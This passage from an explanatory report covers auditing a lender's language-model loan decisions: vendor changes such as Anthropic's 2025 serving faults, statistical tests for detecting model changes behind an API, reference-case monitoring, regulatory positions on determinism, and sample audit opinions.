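| Thresholds | An analyst changes the probability below which an application goes to an underwriter | A log of settings that requires approval |
| Document store | Someone uploads a new credit policy, or the search program rebuilds its index | Dated copies of the index and the retrieved passages |
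| Vendor updates | The vendor redirects a model name, changes a default or adds a filter | The vendor's notices and regular re-runs |
| Serving software | An engineer installs a routine update on the lender's own server | Hashes of the software and a test after each update |

On October 8, 2026, for example, Google began redirecting requests for Gemini 3.7 Flash to Gemini 3.8 Flash. A lender using the older name could have recorded every change it made and still had no entry in its change log for that day.

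A vendor's promise to keep a model version fixed covers only part of the system. Anthropic promises in its documentation not to update the weights (the model's learned numbers) or configuration behind an existing model name, but Facchini notes that this promise excludes infrastructure, routing, safety filters and default settings. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) reports that behaviour changed under one such fixed name. One component of the measured bias fell by half while a related component stayed the same, so a single overall score could have hidden the change.

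The lender can treat all five kinds of change as program changes and test each one before it takes effect, as *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) recommends for vendor updates. This works only when the vendor lets customers choose when to switch. In the paper's small manual trial, a database function from Claude Sonnet 4 passed every test one day and failed one the next day. The paper suggests that a silent infrastructure change was the cause, but ordinary variation between runs could also explain a single failure.

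### What a vendor's assurance report covers

A report by the vendor's own auditor must include tests of the vendor's controls over a stated period to count as evidence that they worked. Under the PCAOB's *AS 2601*, a report on the design of the controls on a single date only helps the lender's auditor plan the audit.

Suppose the vendor's report includes such tests and covers January to September. According to the report, engineers needed approval for every change to the servers, and all 40 changes in the sample had it. Under paragraphs .B21 and .B22 of AS 2201, the lender's auditor has to assess the report's period, scope and results, and check any controls that the lender should operate according to the report. For October to December, the auditor should ask the lender's management about changes at the vendor (paragraph .B24). This is weak evidence, because management may know only what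 the vendor has announced. The auditor can also contact or visit the vendor, or request more tests. Under paragraph .B27, the auditor should not refer to the vendor's report in the final opinion, and so cannot pass responsibility for the conclusion to the vendor's auditor.

The 40 approvals show that the vendor authorised its changes, but benchmarking requires evidence that the control did not change. A vendor with excellent change control may still change its servers every week. The report would also not cover the lender's own instructions, documents and thresholds. If the vendor rents its servers from a cloud company, that company's controls matter too. The PCAOB's auditing interpretation *AI 18* gives guidance on such arrangements.

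The auditor can also test the lender's own checks on the vendor. Besides resubmitting a sample of applications to the model, the lender could test accuracy by having underwriters decide the same applications independently.

### Anthropic's serving faults in 2025

Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes how three faults in the company's servers and software made Claude's answers worse in August and September 2025.

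- **Wrong servers.** From August 5, Anthropic's system sent some Claude Sonnet 4 requests to servers set up for much longer inputs. This affected about 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests at first. On August 29, a routine change in how the company spread traffic across its servers made the problem worse, and in the worst hour, on August 31, it affected 16%. Anthropic deployed a fix on September 4.
- **Corrupted output.** On August 25, a wrong setting on servers with Google's AI chips occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that made no sense, such as Thai characters in an English answer. It affected two Opus models until August 28 and Sonnet 4 until September 2.
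- **Missing tokens.** New code for choosing tokens, which Anthropic deployed on August 25 or 26 (the post-mortem gives both dates), exposed a fault in other software. The most probable token sometimes dropped out of consideration. Anthropic confirmed the effect on Haiku 3.5 and suspected it in two other models.

Users began complaining in early August, but Anthropic did not start investigating until late August. It fixed the routing fault 30 days after the fault began. Anthropic's evaluations missed the problems, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. The company also tested changes on small groups of users before releasing them more widely, but this did not stop the faults. An auditor could still have concluded in an assurance report that this process worked as designed in August.

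If the fictional lender had used Sonnet 4 directly from Anthropic, it would have sent about 4,300 applications between August 5 and 28. At a misrouting rate of 0.8%, about 35 would have gone to the wrong servers, and the lender could not have identified them. The lender's own rate could have been much higher, because follow-up requests tended to go to the same server as the first one. Through Amazon's cloud service, the share of misrouted requests never exceeded 0.18%.

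Customers learned the dates of the faults late. On September 9, *Anthropic status* (Willison, 2025) quoted a notice that dated the Sonnet 4 fault to August 5, five weeks earlier. Three days later, *Model output quality* (Anthropic, 2025) added Opus 3 to the affected models. An auditor who had relied on the earlier notice would have wrongly cleared a lender that used Opus 3.

### Checking whether the model is still the same

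Customers do not have to wait for a notice, because statistical tests can detect some changes from outside. The cheapest method uses the probabilities that some services return with their answers. Chauvin and colleagues send the single letter "x" many times in two periods and average the logarithm of each possible first token's probability. They then calculate the average gap between the periods:

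S = (1/n) Σᵢ |āᵢ(earlier) − āᵢ(later)|

Here n is the number of tokens, and āᵢ is the average for token i. The averages fluctuate even when nothing has changed, so the test also estimates how large S gets by chance. All the readings are shuffled into two random groups and S is recalculated, many times over. If only 1% of the shuffles give an S at least as large as the real one, chance is an unlikely explanation.

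The researchers checked 189 endpoints (each a model served by one provider) every hour for more than four months, using a stricter alarm rule to avoid false positives. They found 37 suspected changes, 34 of them in models that anyone can download, and none at OpenAI. Two of the providers they contacted replied, and both declined to give details. Hourly checks would cost about $0.14 a year at GPT-4.1's prices.

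The method in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) needs only the output text, so it can be used with the many services that do not return probabilities. It looks for prompts on which the two most likely first tokens are almost equally likely, so that the model gives different answers even at temperature 0. A tiny change to the model usually makes one answer appear every time. If a prompt used to give two answers equally often, three new runs on an unchanged model would all give the same answer 25% of the time by chance. With five such prompts, this would happen on all five only 0.1% of the time.

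Over 23 days, this method found lasting changes at 8 of 53 endpoints. A public changelog confirmed one of them, in which the hosting company Together AI had replaced a Mistral model with an entirely different one. The method needs a temperature at or near 0, so it does not suit models that no longer let customers set the temperature.

The most recent test, from October 2026, checks whether the vendor is serving the model it claims to serve. *API-TAIL* (2026) requires a downloadable copy of that model, which calculates how surprising each token of an answer is:

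z = Σₜ (sₜ − Hₜ) / √(Σₜ σₜ²)

For token t, sₜ is the actual surprise (the negative logarithm of the token's probability), Hₜ is the expected surprise under the model, and σₜ² is the variance of the surprise. An honest vendor may use an unusual temperature, which shifts the z-scores of all its answers, so the test first picks the temperature that best centres them. It then counts the answers with z above 3 and compares that count with the highest count that legitimate settings usually produce.

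With 200 requests, the test wrongly flagged 26 honest endpoints at most 6.9% of the time. When another model secretly answered 10% of the requests, the test detected the substitution at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 settings. But in one setting, where the substitute was the previous release of the same model, the test never detected it when it answered 10% of the requests, and detected it only 7% of the time when it answered 25%.

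None of these methods tests loan decisions. The probability method can detect a change too small to affect any applicant, while API-TAIL is designed to tolerate changes in settings that could reverse a borderline decision. The lender can use the cheap tests every day as an early warning, but it also has to re-run actual applications.

### Monitoring with 200 reference cases

*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) points out that none of the studies it reviews on changes in deployed models states the smallest change it could detect. The lender can work out this limit in advance for a monthly re-run of loan applications.

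In March, the lender draws 200 applications at random as a reference set and stores the decisions. Each month it runs the same applications through the live system, with the original credit checks and dates, and counts the decisions that differ from March. Because the test uses the live instructions and document store, it also covers changes to them.

Some decisions will differ even if nothing has changed. With a disagreement rate of 1.7%, the average is 3.4 of the 200. The lender therefore raises an alarm only when nine or more differ, which happens by chance with probability:

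P(X ≥ 9) = 1 − Σₖ₌₀⁸ C(200, k) × 0.017ᵏ × 0.983²⁰⁰⁻ᵏ = 0.8%

If the months are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in twelve months is 1 − 0.992¹², or about 9%. If the lender set the alarm at eight, the chance would be about 23%.

The monthly results are not fully independent, because each month uses the same set. If 4% of the lender's applications are unstable and the rest never change, a set with eight or fewer unstable applications can never produce a false alarm, while a set with 14 would produce at least one in about half of all years. The lender should run the set several times in March to learn its normal count, and adjust the alarm if necessary.

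The price of few false alarms is that the lender misses small changes:

| Decisions that now differ from March | Expected count | Chance of an alarm in one month | Chance within three months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7% (no change) | 3.4 | 0.8% | 2% |
| 3% | 6 | 15% | 39% |
| 4% | 8 | 41% | 79% |
| 5% | 10 | 67% | 96% |
| 7% | 14 | 94% | over 99% |

A rise from 1.7% to 3% would affect about 65 more applicants a month, and the alarm would take almost seven months on average to go off. Using 1,000 reference cases and an alarm threshold of 28 would keep the false alarm rate about the same and give about a two-thirds chance of catching this rise in the first month. The extra 800 runs need no human work unless the alarm goes off.

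The design can also miss changes that affect a small group. Suppose a vendor's update reverses every decision for couriers, who make up 2% of applicants. This would affect 1,200 people a year but only about four reference cases, so the alarm would go off in roughly one month in four. The lender can add a separate set of reference cases for each group that matters. It should also record the direction of the differences, because seven changes that all turn approvals into declines are more worrying than seven that go both ways.

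Faults that are brief or affect few requests are also easy to miss. A routing fault that affected 0.8% of requests would reach one or two of the 200 re-runs and might not change the decisions. If the lender ran the whole set on the first day of each month, it would miss a fault that lasted from the 10th to the 14th. Running about ten cases each working day would give it some chance of noticing the fault.

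The lender should compare each month's decisions with the March decisions. If it compared them with the previous month's instead, the model could drift a little every month without setting off the alarm.

Suppose 12 decisions differ in October, and 11 differ when the lender runs the set again the next day. The auditor should treat this as a change, look for its cause, and draw a new sample of applications for the rest of the year. The March result may also have stopped holding before the October run, because even a rise to 5% goes unnoticed in a third of months. The auditor should use the change logs and the daily tests to find when the change began, and re-run extra applications from August and September if the system from those months is still available.

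## Deciding how much inconsistency is acceptable and wording the conclusion

A test can show that two runs of the lender's model disagree on 1.7% of applications, but not whether 1.7% is acceptable. European medicines regulators and COSO, an influential US body on internal control, have taken opposite positions on whether a rate above zero is ever acceptable for important decisions.

### The case for identical outputs

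In July 2025, the European Commission and PIC/S, a network of medicines inspectorates, opened a consultation on *Annex 22*, a draft AI annex to the EU's rules for manufacturing medicines. The draft covers models in critical uses, meaning uses that directly affect patient safety, product quality or data integrity. These models must be deterministic and must not learn during use. The draft rules out generative AI and large language models for critical uses, but allows them in other work if qualified staff take responsibility for checking that the output suits its purpose.

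The annex would not bind a lender, but the best argument for it, that evidence about a deterministic system remains valid over time, applies to any automated decision. Drapeau (2026), in *Europe Tried to Ban Generative AI From Critical GMP*, describes validation, much like benchmarking, as a claim about continuity between the system tested yesterday and the one running tomorrow. If a frozen deterministic model rejects a photograph of a cracked vial, it will reject that photograph every time, so a single different result proves that something has changed.

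The lender re-runs 200 reference cases each month. If a change raised the disagreement rate from 1.7% to 3%, the alarm would go off only 15% of the time, because the increase is hard to distinguish from the model's ordinary variation. If the model were deterministic, the lender could raise the alarm at the first mismatch and would detect a change that altered 1.3% of decisions 93% of the time.

Determinism can also support a claim that the disagreement rate is zero, which no sample can. Even 10,000 matching pairs are compatible with a rate of 0.03%, or 18 of the lender's applicants a year. A drug maker that needs a rate of zero, because one bad batch could kill patients, has to establish it from how the system works.

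The draft's exclusion of all language models is less convincing, because a language model that runs with batch-invariant routines can meet the draft's own definition of deterministic. Few language models would qualify even without the exclusion, because the draft also requires test data that the developers never used in training, and control over changes to the model. Drapeau points out that the customer of a hosted model may be unable to provide either.

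### The revision of the draft

The European Medicines Agency (EMA), whose inspectors' group is drafting the annex, received about 1,300 comments on it. According to the agency's notes of a February 2026 meeting (EMA, 2026), industry associations asked for language models to be allowed in critical uses under a robust risk-based framework, but the regulators took no position.

EMA's *Good manufacturing practice* (2026), which announced an expert workshop on June 30 and July 1, reports that the consultation suggested support for allowing such models. EMA asked the experts how far guardrails (safeguards that check or block a model's outputs) can prevent harm, and whether there are critical decisions for which "no combination of guardrails and oversight would be sufficient". The first day was public, and EMA's *Draft agenda Annex 22 Expert Workshop* (2026) assigned all six topics to speakers from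 industry and professional associations. The drafting group reviewed the contributions in private on the second day.

Before the workshop, Brendan Cuddy, who chairs the inspectors' group, had described the choice in Cell & Gene's *What Reliance, Annex 1, And AI Mean For The Future Of GMP* (2026). The drafting group had to decide whether the text could shift its focus from whether a model is deterministic to how it affects product quality and patient safety, and how to reduce the risks.

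EMA's *The 3-year work plan for the Inspectors Working Group* (2026) sets the last quarter of 2026 as the target for giving the Commission a final text. The annex was still a consultation draft on November 4, according to Pharmaceutical Online's *What Europe's Draft Annex 22 Actually Asks Of Human Oversight Of AI*, so the published position still excluded language models.

### The case for tolerating some variation

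The Committee of Sponsoring Organizations of the Treadway Commission (COSO) wrote the framework that companies most commonly use to evaluate internal control over financial reporting. Its February 2026 guidance, *Achieving Effective Internal Control Over Generative AI (GenAI)* (Emett, 2026), accepts that outputs are probabilistic and recommends treating them as claims that need validation, not as facts. The definition of a control failure may also have to change from a single pass or fail to tolerance ranges for accuracy, bias, data leakage and other qualities.

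The best argument for this position is that a control exists to keep errors from doing harm, and a process with variable parts can do that if something catches the errors. Drapeau notes that drug makers already work this way. They use potency tests on living cells, which naturally vary, and employ people, whose judgement varies from day to day. They set limits on the variation and monitor it. Insisting that a system repeat its results can also favour the worse system, as it would have in Khatchadourian's banking test, where the more consistent model was much less accurate.

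COSO's position is stricter than it may seem. Emett recommends first asking whether deterministic automation would do the job more reliably. Where the stakes are high, the guidance suggests keeping the AI's assistance separate from the authoritative decision. Under the guidance, a company relies on AI when the output is part of its evidence that a financial control works, but not if an employee redoes the work on all items, or on a sample, and documents the result.

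By this definition, the fictional lender relies on its model because approvals take effect without review. It would need to document the instructions, settings and model version; justify its samples; resolve exceptions; and keep enough evidence of all this. If it called the model's outputs "claims" but validated none of them, it would not be following the guidance.

Human review of single outputs has limits too. In Pharmaceutical Online, the consultant Sachin Bhandari describes a drug company whose AI tool rated the risk of manufacturing incidents. Staff approved every rating, and each looked reasonable. Only a comparison of several months of results showed that one site never got a high rating, though some of its incidents should have. The tool had learned from a site that made sterile products, so it looked for words such as "sterile", but this site did packaging. Deloitte's *COSO Releases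 Publication on Internal Controls Related to Generative AI* (2026) draws a similar lesson from COSO's guidance and calls for continuous monitoring instead of assurance at a single point in time.

### Whether beating people is enough

The lender could defend a rate of 1.7% by arguing that people would be less consistent. *Noise* (2021), by Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein, describes noise audits, in which several professionals judge the same case independently. At one insurance company, the premiums that two underwriters set for the same customer typically differed by 55% of their average. If one chose 9,500, the other might choose 16,700. The typical difference was 43% for the staff who valued claims. The company's executives had expected differences of about 10%.

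These figures concern prices, so they do not show how often two loan underwriters would reach different decisions. The lender would have to measure that itself. Draft Annex 22 would in effect require such a measurement, because a model would have to perform at least as well as the process it replaces. Drapeau calls this a trap, since most organisations have never measured the error rate of their human processes.

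Suppose two of the lender's underwriters independently decide the same 300 old applications and disagree on 36, or 12%. Comparing two people is fair here because an applicant's file would go to whichever underwriter was free. The underwriters would then be about seven times as inconsistent as the model.

That is a good reason for the lender to use the model, but it does not establish how far the auditor can generalize from a test result. If a model varies less than people but more than ordinary software, the auditor may need a smaller sample than for human decisions, but a single test, which was enough for the interest program, is not enough.

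The lender may also have lost a safeguard when it automated the decision. A supervisor can identify a lenient underwriter by comparing approval rates across underwriters, but that comparison isn't possible when one model decides all 60,000 applications.

### What a fixed seed hides

A lender can get perfect repetition by fixing the seed, if its model allows this and the serving is deterministic. Suppose the model approves an application in 52% of runs and refers it in 48%. With a fixed seed, it might approve the application every time or refer it every time, depending on which seed the lender chose. An auditor who re-ran the application with that seed would find perfect agreement, although nothing in the file or the credit policy explains the decision.

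In the earlier example, 4% of the lender's applications (2,400 a year) were unstable, with a flip probability of 0.3. About 720 applicants a year therefore got a decision other than their usual one. If the lender picks a seed at random and keeps it, the expected number is still 720. But the disagreement rate in a repeat test falls from 1.68% to zero, so the auditor can no longer detect the problem or identify the uncertain applications.

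Stored answers have the same effect. If the service returns the first decision whenever an identical file comes in, the model has run only once. A new scan of the same payslip is a different file, so it triggers a new decision, which may not match the first.

Temperature 0 is somewhat better. If the model's only output is the decision, it always gives the most probable one, so the 720 unusual decisions disappear. However, an application at 52% still looks as certain as one at 99%. And if the model writes an assessment first, choosing the most probable word at each step can lead to a decision that most ordinary runs would not reach.

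Fixed outputs let the lender reproduce a disputed decision and investigate it. They also prevent applicants from gaining approval by resubmitting the same application. If a model approves an application in 30% of runs, someone who submits it five times has an 83% chance of at least one approval.

The auditor can keep the benefits of a fixed seed and still measure the uncertainty by testing in two stages. Before the lender fixes the seed, the auditor runs each sampled application under several seeds and reports how often the decisions differ. After the seed is fixed, the auditor checks that repeated runs give identical outputs. If the model has no random draw to vary, the auditor can instead make irrelevant changes to the file, such as reordering the documents.

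The objection shows that determinism is not enough, but the draft Annex 22 does not assume that it is. Under the draft, a deterministic model would still have to meet accuracy criteria, separately for different groups of cases if necessary. The draft also suggests marking a result "undecided" when the model's confidence in it is very low. A lender that did no more than fix its seed would be following only the easiest part of the draft.

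### Three remedies and their costs

One way to reduce real inconsistency is to run each application three times and take the majority. If a single run departs from the usual decision with probability q, the majority does so with probability:

3q²(1 − q) + q³

| Flip probability of one run | Majority of three | Majority of five |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.028 | 0.009 |
| 0.3 | 0.216 | 0.163 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

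The method works well for applications that were already fairly stable but does not help when the outcomes are evenly split. It would reduce the lender's unusual decisions from 720 to about 520 a year. The runs must be independent, since three runs with the same seed count as only one. The lender also needs a rule for applications that get three different outcomes, and the obvious choice is to refer them to an underwriter.

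Another remedy is to run each application twice and send it to an underwriter if the decisions differ. Of the 2,400 unstable applications, 42% (about 1,010) would go to an underwriter. In another 9% (about 220), both runs would give the same unusual decision and nobody would notice. At 20 minutes a file, the extra reviews would take about 340 hours a year.

The underwriters are also inconsistent, probably at a rate above 12% on files this difficult. With this remedy, the outcome could therefore depend on who happens to review the file instead of on random variation in the model. Under the draft PIC/S annex, a company that tests a model less because a person makes the final decision should monitor that person's training and consistency as it would for any manual process.

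Drapeau suggests testing whether reviewers catch specific errors under realistic time pressure. The lender could plant files in which the model has counted a bonus as salary, and see how many the underwriters correct. Drapeau considers a reviewer qualified only for one system, version and task, so a new model version would require a new assessment.

The lender could also have the model extract facts and let fixed rules decide. Suppose the policy caps debt payments at 40% of income, and the model finds a monthly income of 2,400 in one run and 2,900 in another because it counted a bonus. An applicant who pays 600 a month on debts is well under the limit either way. For one who pays 1,000, the ratio is 42% in the first run and 34% in the second, so the decision changes. Errors in the extracted facts therefore affect the outcome only near a limit, and the auditor can check each fact against the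 payslips.

The rules are hard to write. "Income looks stable" might become "no month in the last six is more than 20% below the average", which would exclude a seasonal worker whom an underwriter would approve. Extraction can also fail on particular kinds of document. In one of Emett's example cases, a tool found contract clauses accurately in clean files but did much worse on scanned faxes. The lender's scanned bank statements could cause the same problem.

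| Remedy | Unusual automatic decisions a year | Extra cost | What the auditor then tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 720 | None | Single decisions |
| Majority of three | About 520 | 120,000 runs | The majority decision, counted as one |
| Underwriter if two runs differ | About 220 | 60,000 runs and 340 hours of review | The final outcome, including the underwriters' consistency |
| Model extracts facts, rules decide | Depends on how many applicants are near a limit | Writing and updating the rules | Each extracted fact, and the rules as ordinary software |

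The last remedy suits an auditor best because it makes the deciding step an ordinary automated control again. It also suits credit policy better than it suits most other judgements, since much of the policy is already numerical. If the lender wants real judgement on irregular incomes, it can use facts in the file to decide which of those cases go to an underwriter, so that the referral itself isn't left to chance.

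### Setting a tolerance from the consequences

An auditor can set the tolerance according to the harm that a disagreement between runs could cause. For the lender, the worst disagreement is when one run approves an application and the other declines it. The lender may then have made a loan that its policy forbids or turned away a customer it should have accepted. If one of the runs refers the application, the usual harm is a delay or a missed human check.

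The lender's accounts estimate future loan losses on the assumption that the loans meet its credit policy. Suppose a loan that breaks the policy loses 3,000 more than a typical loan, and the auditor decides that 1.8 million in unexpected losses from such loans would matter to readers of the accounts. The limit is then 600 such loans, or 1% of the year's applications.

This limit on loans can also serve as a limit on the disagreement rate. For an application that switches between two outcomes, two runs disagree with probability 2q(1 − q), where q is the probability of the less usual decision. The usual decision comes up at least half the time, so 1 − q is at least 0.5 and the probability of disagreement is at least q. The disagreement rate is therefore at least the share of applicants who get an unusual decision. If one run approves and the other declines for at most 1% of applications, at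 most about 600 applicants a year get the opposite of their usual decision. This figure excludes loans that the model wrongly approves every time, which the auditor needs a separate accuracy test to find.

The lender and the auditor can't use a sum of money to decide how many referrals may depend on chance. They might accept 1,200 a year, or 2%, because most would delay the applicant by only a day or two. The overall tolerance would then be 3%, with a separate limit of 1% for switches between approval and decline. An emergency department that used a model to sort 60,000 patients by urgency could hardly accept 3%, because chance could affect how long 1,800 of them waited.

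The acceptable limit also depends on the purpose of the audit. Wrongful refusals barely affect the lender's accounts, but a consumer regulator might consider them the main harm and set a stricter limit.

With 1,000 applications run twice, the auditor can support both limits at 95% confidence if at most 20 pairs disagree and at most 4 of these switch between approval and decline. A model with a true disagreement rate of 1.68% would produce 20 or fewer disagreements about 82% of the time. The draft Annex 22 also requires a company to fix its acceptance criteria before testing starts. A process expert must define the criteria, and someone must approve them.

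### Reasonable and limited assurance

The auditor also has to decide how much assurance to give. For reasonable assurance, the auditor does enough work to state a positive opinion, such as "the model decided applications consistently". Limited assurance requires less work, often mainly questions to staff and analysis of existing records. The auditor then concludes only that nothing has come to their attention to suggest that the claim is wrong. The IAASB's standard ISAE 3000 covers both levels for assurance work other than audits and reviews of past financial information.

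For limited assurance, the lender's auditor might read the change logs, compare the year's resubmitted applications and run 59 applications twice. If all 59 pairs matched, the auditor could give the negative conclusion. If four pairs disagreed, the auditor would need to do more work to find out whether the claim was wrong, and could not leave the disagreements out or lower the level of assurance further.

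The 95% confidence in the sampling plan covers only the risk that the sample is unrepresentative by chance, so it is not a measure of reasonable assurance. The auditor could also be wrong because the lender's log is incomplete or the service returned stored answers, and a larger sample would solve neither problem.

### Three conclusions for the lender

In an audit of financial statements, a conclusion about one control normally stays in the auditor's working papers. If the lender commissions a separate report on its model, people who know nothing about the tests will read the conclusion, so it has to include its limits. A sentence such as "the lender uses a fixed seed, so its decisions are repeatable" would be inadequate, because it describes a setting instead of a test result.

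Suppose the lender runs a frozen model on its own servers and the tests go well. With reasonable assurance, the auditor could write:

> In our opinion, the lender's loan model decided applications consistently, in all material respects, from January 1 to December 31. By this we mean that two runs of the same application give different outcomes (approve, refer or decline) at most 3% of the time on average, and switch between approval and decline at most 1% of the time. We drew 1,000 of the year's 60,000 applications at random and ran each twice. We held the model version, instructions, retrieved passages, credit checks and dates fixed and let server traffic vary. The outcomes differed for 14 applications, 2 of which switched between approval and decline. The model and its settings did not change during the year. We did not test whether the outcomes were correct or fair, or whether the wording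 and reasons matched between runs.

With 14 disagreements in 1,000, the auditor can be 95% confident that the overall rate is below 2.2%. Two of these were switches between approval and decline, and the same upper limit for the rate of such switches is about 0.6%.

If the lender uses a vendor's model that changed during the year, the conclusion needs a limit:

> In our opinion, the lender's loan model decided applications consistently, in all material respects, from January 1 to August 31. By this we mean that two runs of the same application give different outcomes (approve, refer or decline) at most 3% of the time on average, and switch between approval and decline at most 1% of the time. In each of these eight months we drew 125 applications at random and ran each twice, holding fixed everything the lender controls. The outcomes differed for 16 of the 1,000 applications, 3 of which switched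 between approval and decline. We could not observe the vendor's servers. We give no opinion on September 1 to December 31, because repeat runs in October showed that the model's decisions had changed, and we could not establish when. We did not test whether the outcomes were correct or fair, or whether the wording and reasons were the same in both runs.

The limit is in the opinion itself, where a hurried reader will see it. The auditor can rely on the model as a control until August. For the other four months, the auditor has to test a new sample on the changed model or examine the loans directly. The auditor can also limit the opinion to certain kinds of application, but must plan a separate sample for each kind. Otherwise the auditor could exclude whichever group happened to do badly.

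If the model fails the test, the conclusion can be shorter:

> In our opinion, the lender's loan model did not decide applications consistently from January 1 to December 31. Before testing, we set a limit of 3% on how often two runs of an application may give different outcomes (approve, refer or decline). We drew 1,000 of the year's 60,000 applications at random and ran each twice with the same model version, instructions, retrieved passages, credit checks and dates. The outcomes differed for 41 applications (4.1%), which corresponds to about 2,460 for the full year. We did not test which outcomes were correct.

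With 41 disagreements, the auditor can be 95% confident that the true rate is above 3%. With 27, the estimate of 2.7% would be within the tolerance, but the true rate could be as high as 3.7%. The auditor should then write that the evidence does not support the claim, without calling the model inconsistent. A larger new sample might show whether the true rate is within the tolerance, if the auditor sets its limits in advance and reports both results.

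After either result, the auditor cannot rely on the model as a control and has to examine more of the loans themselves.
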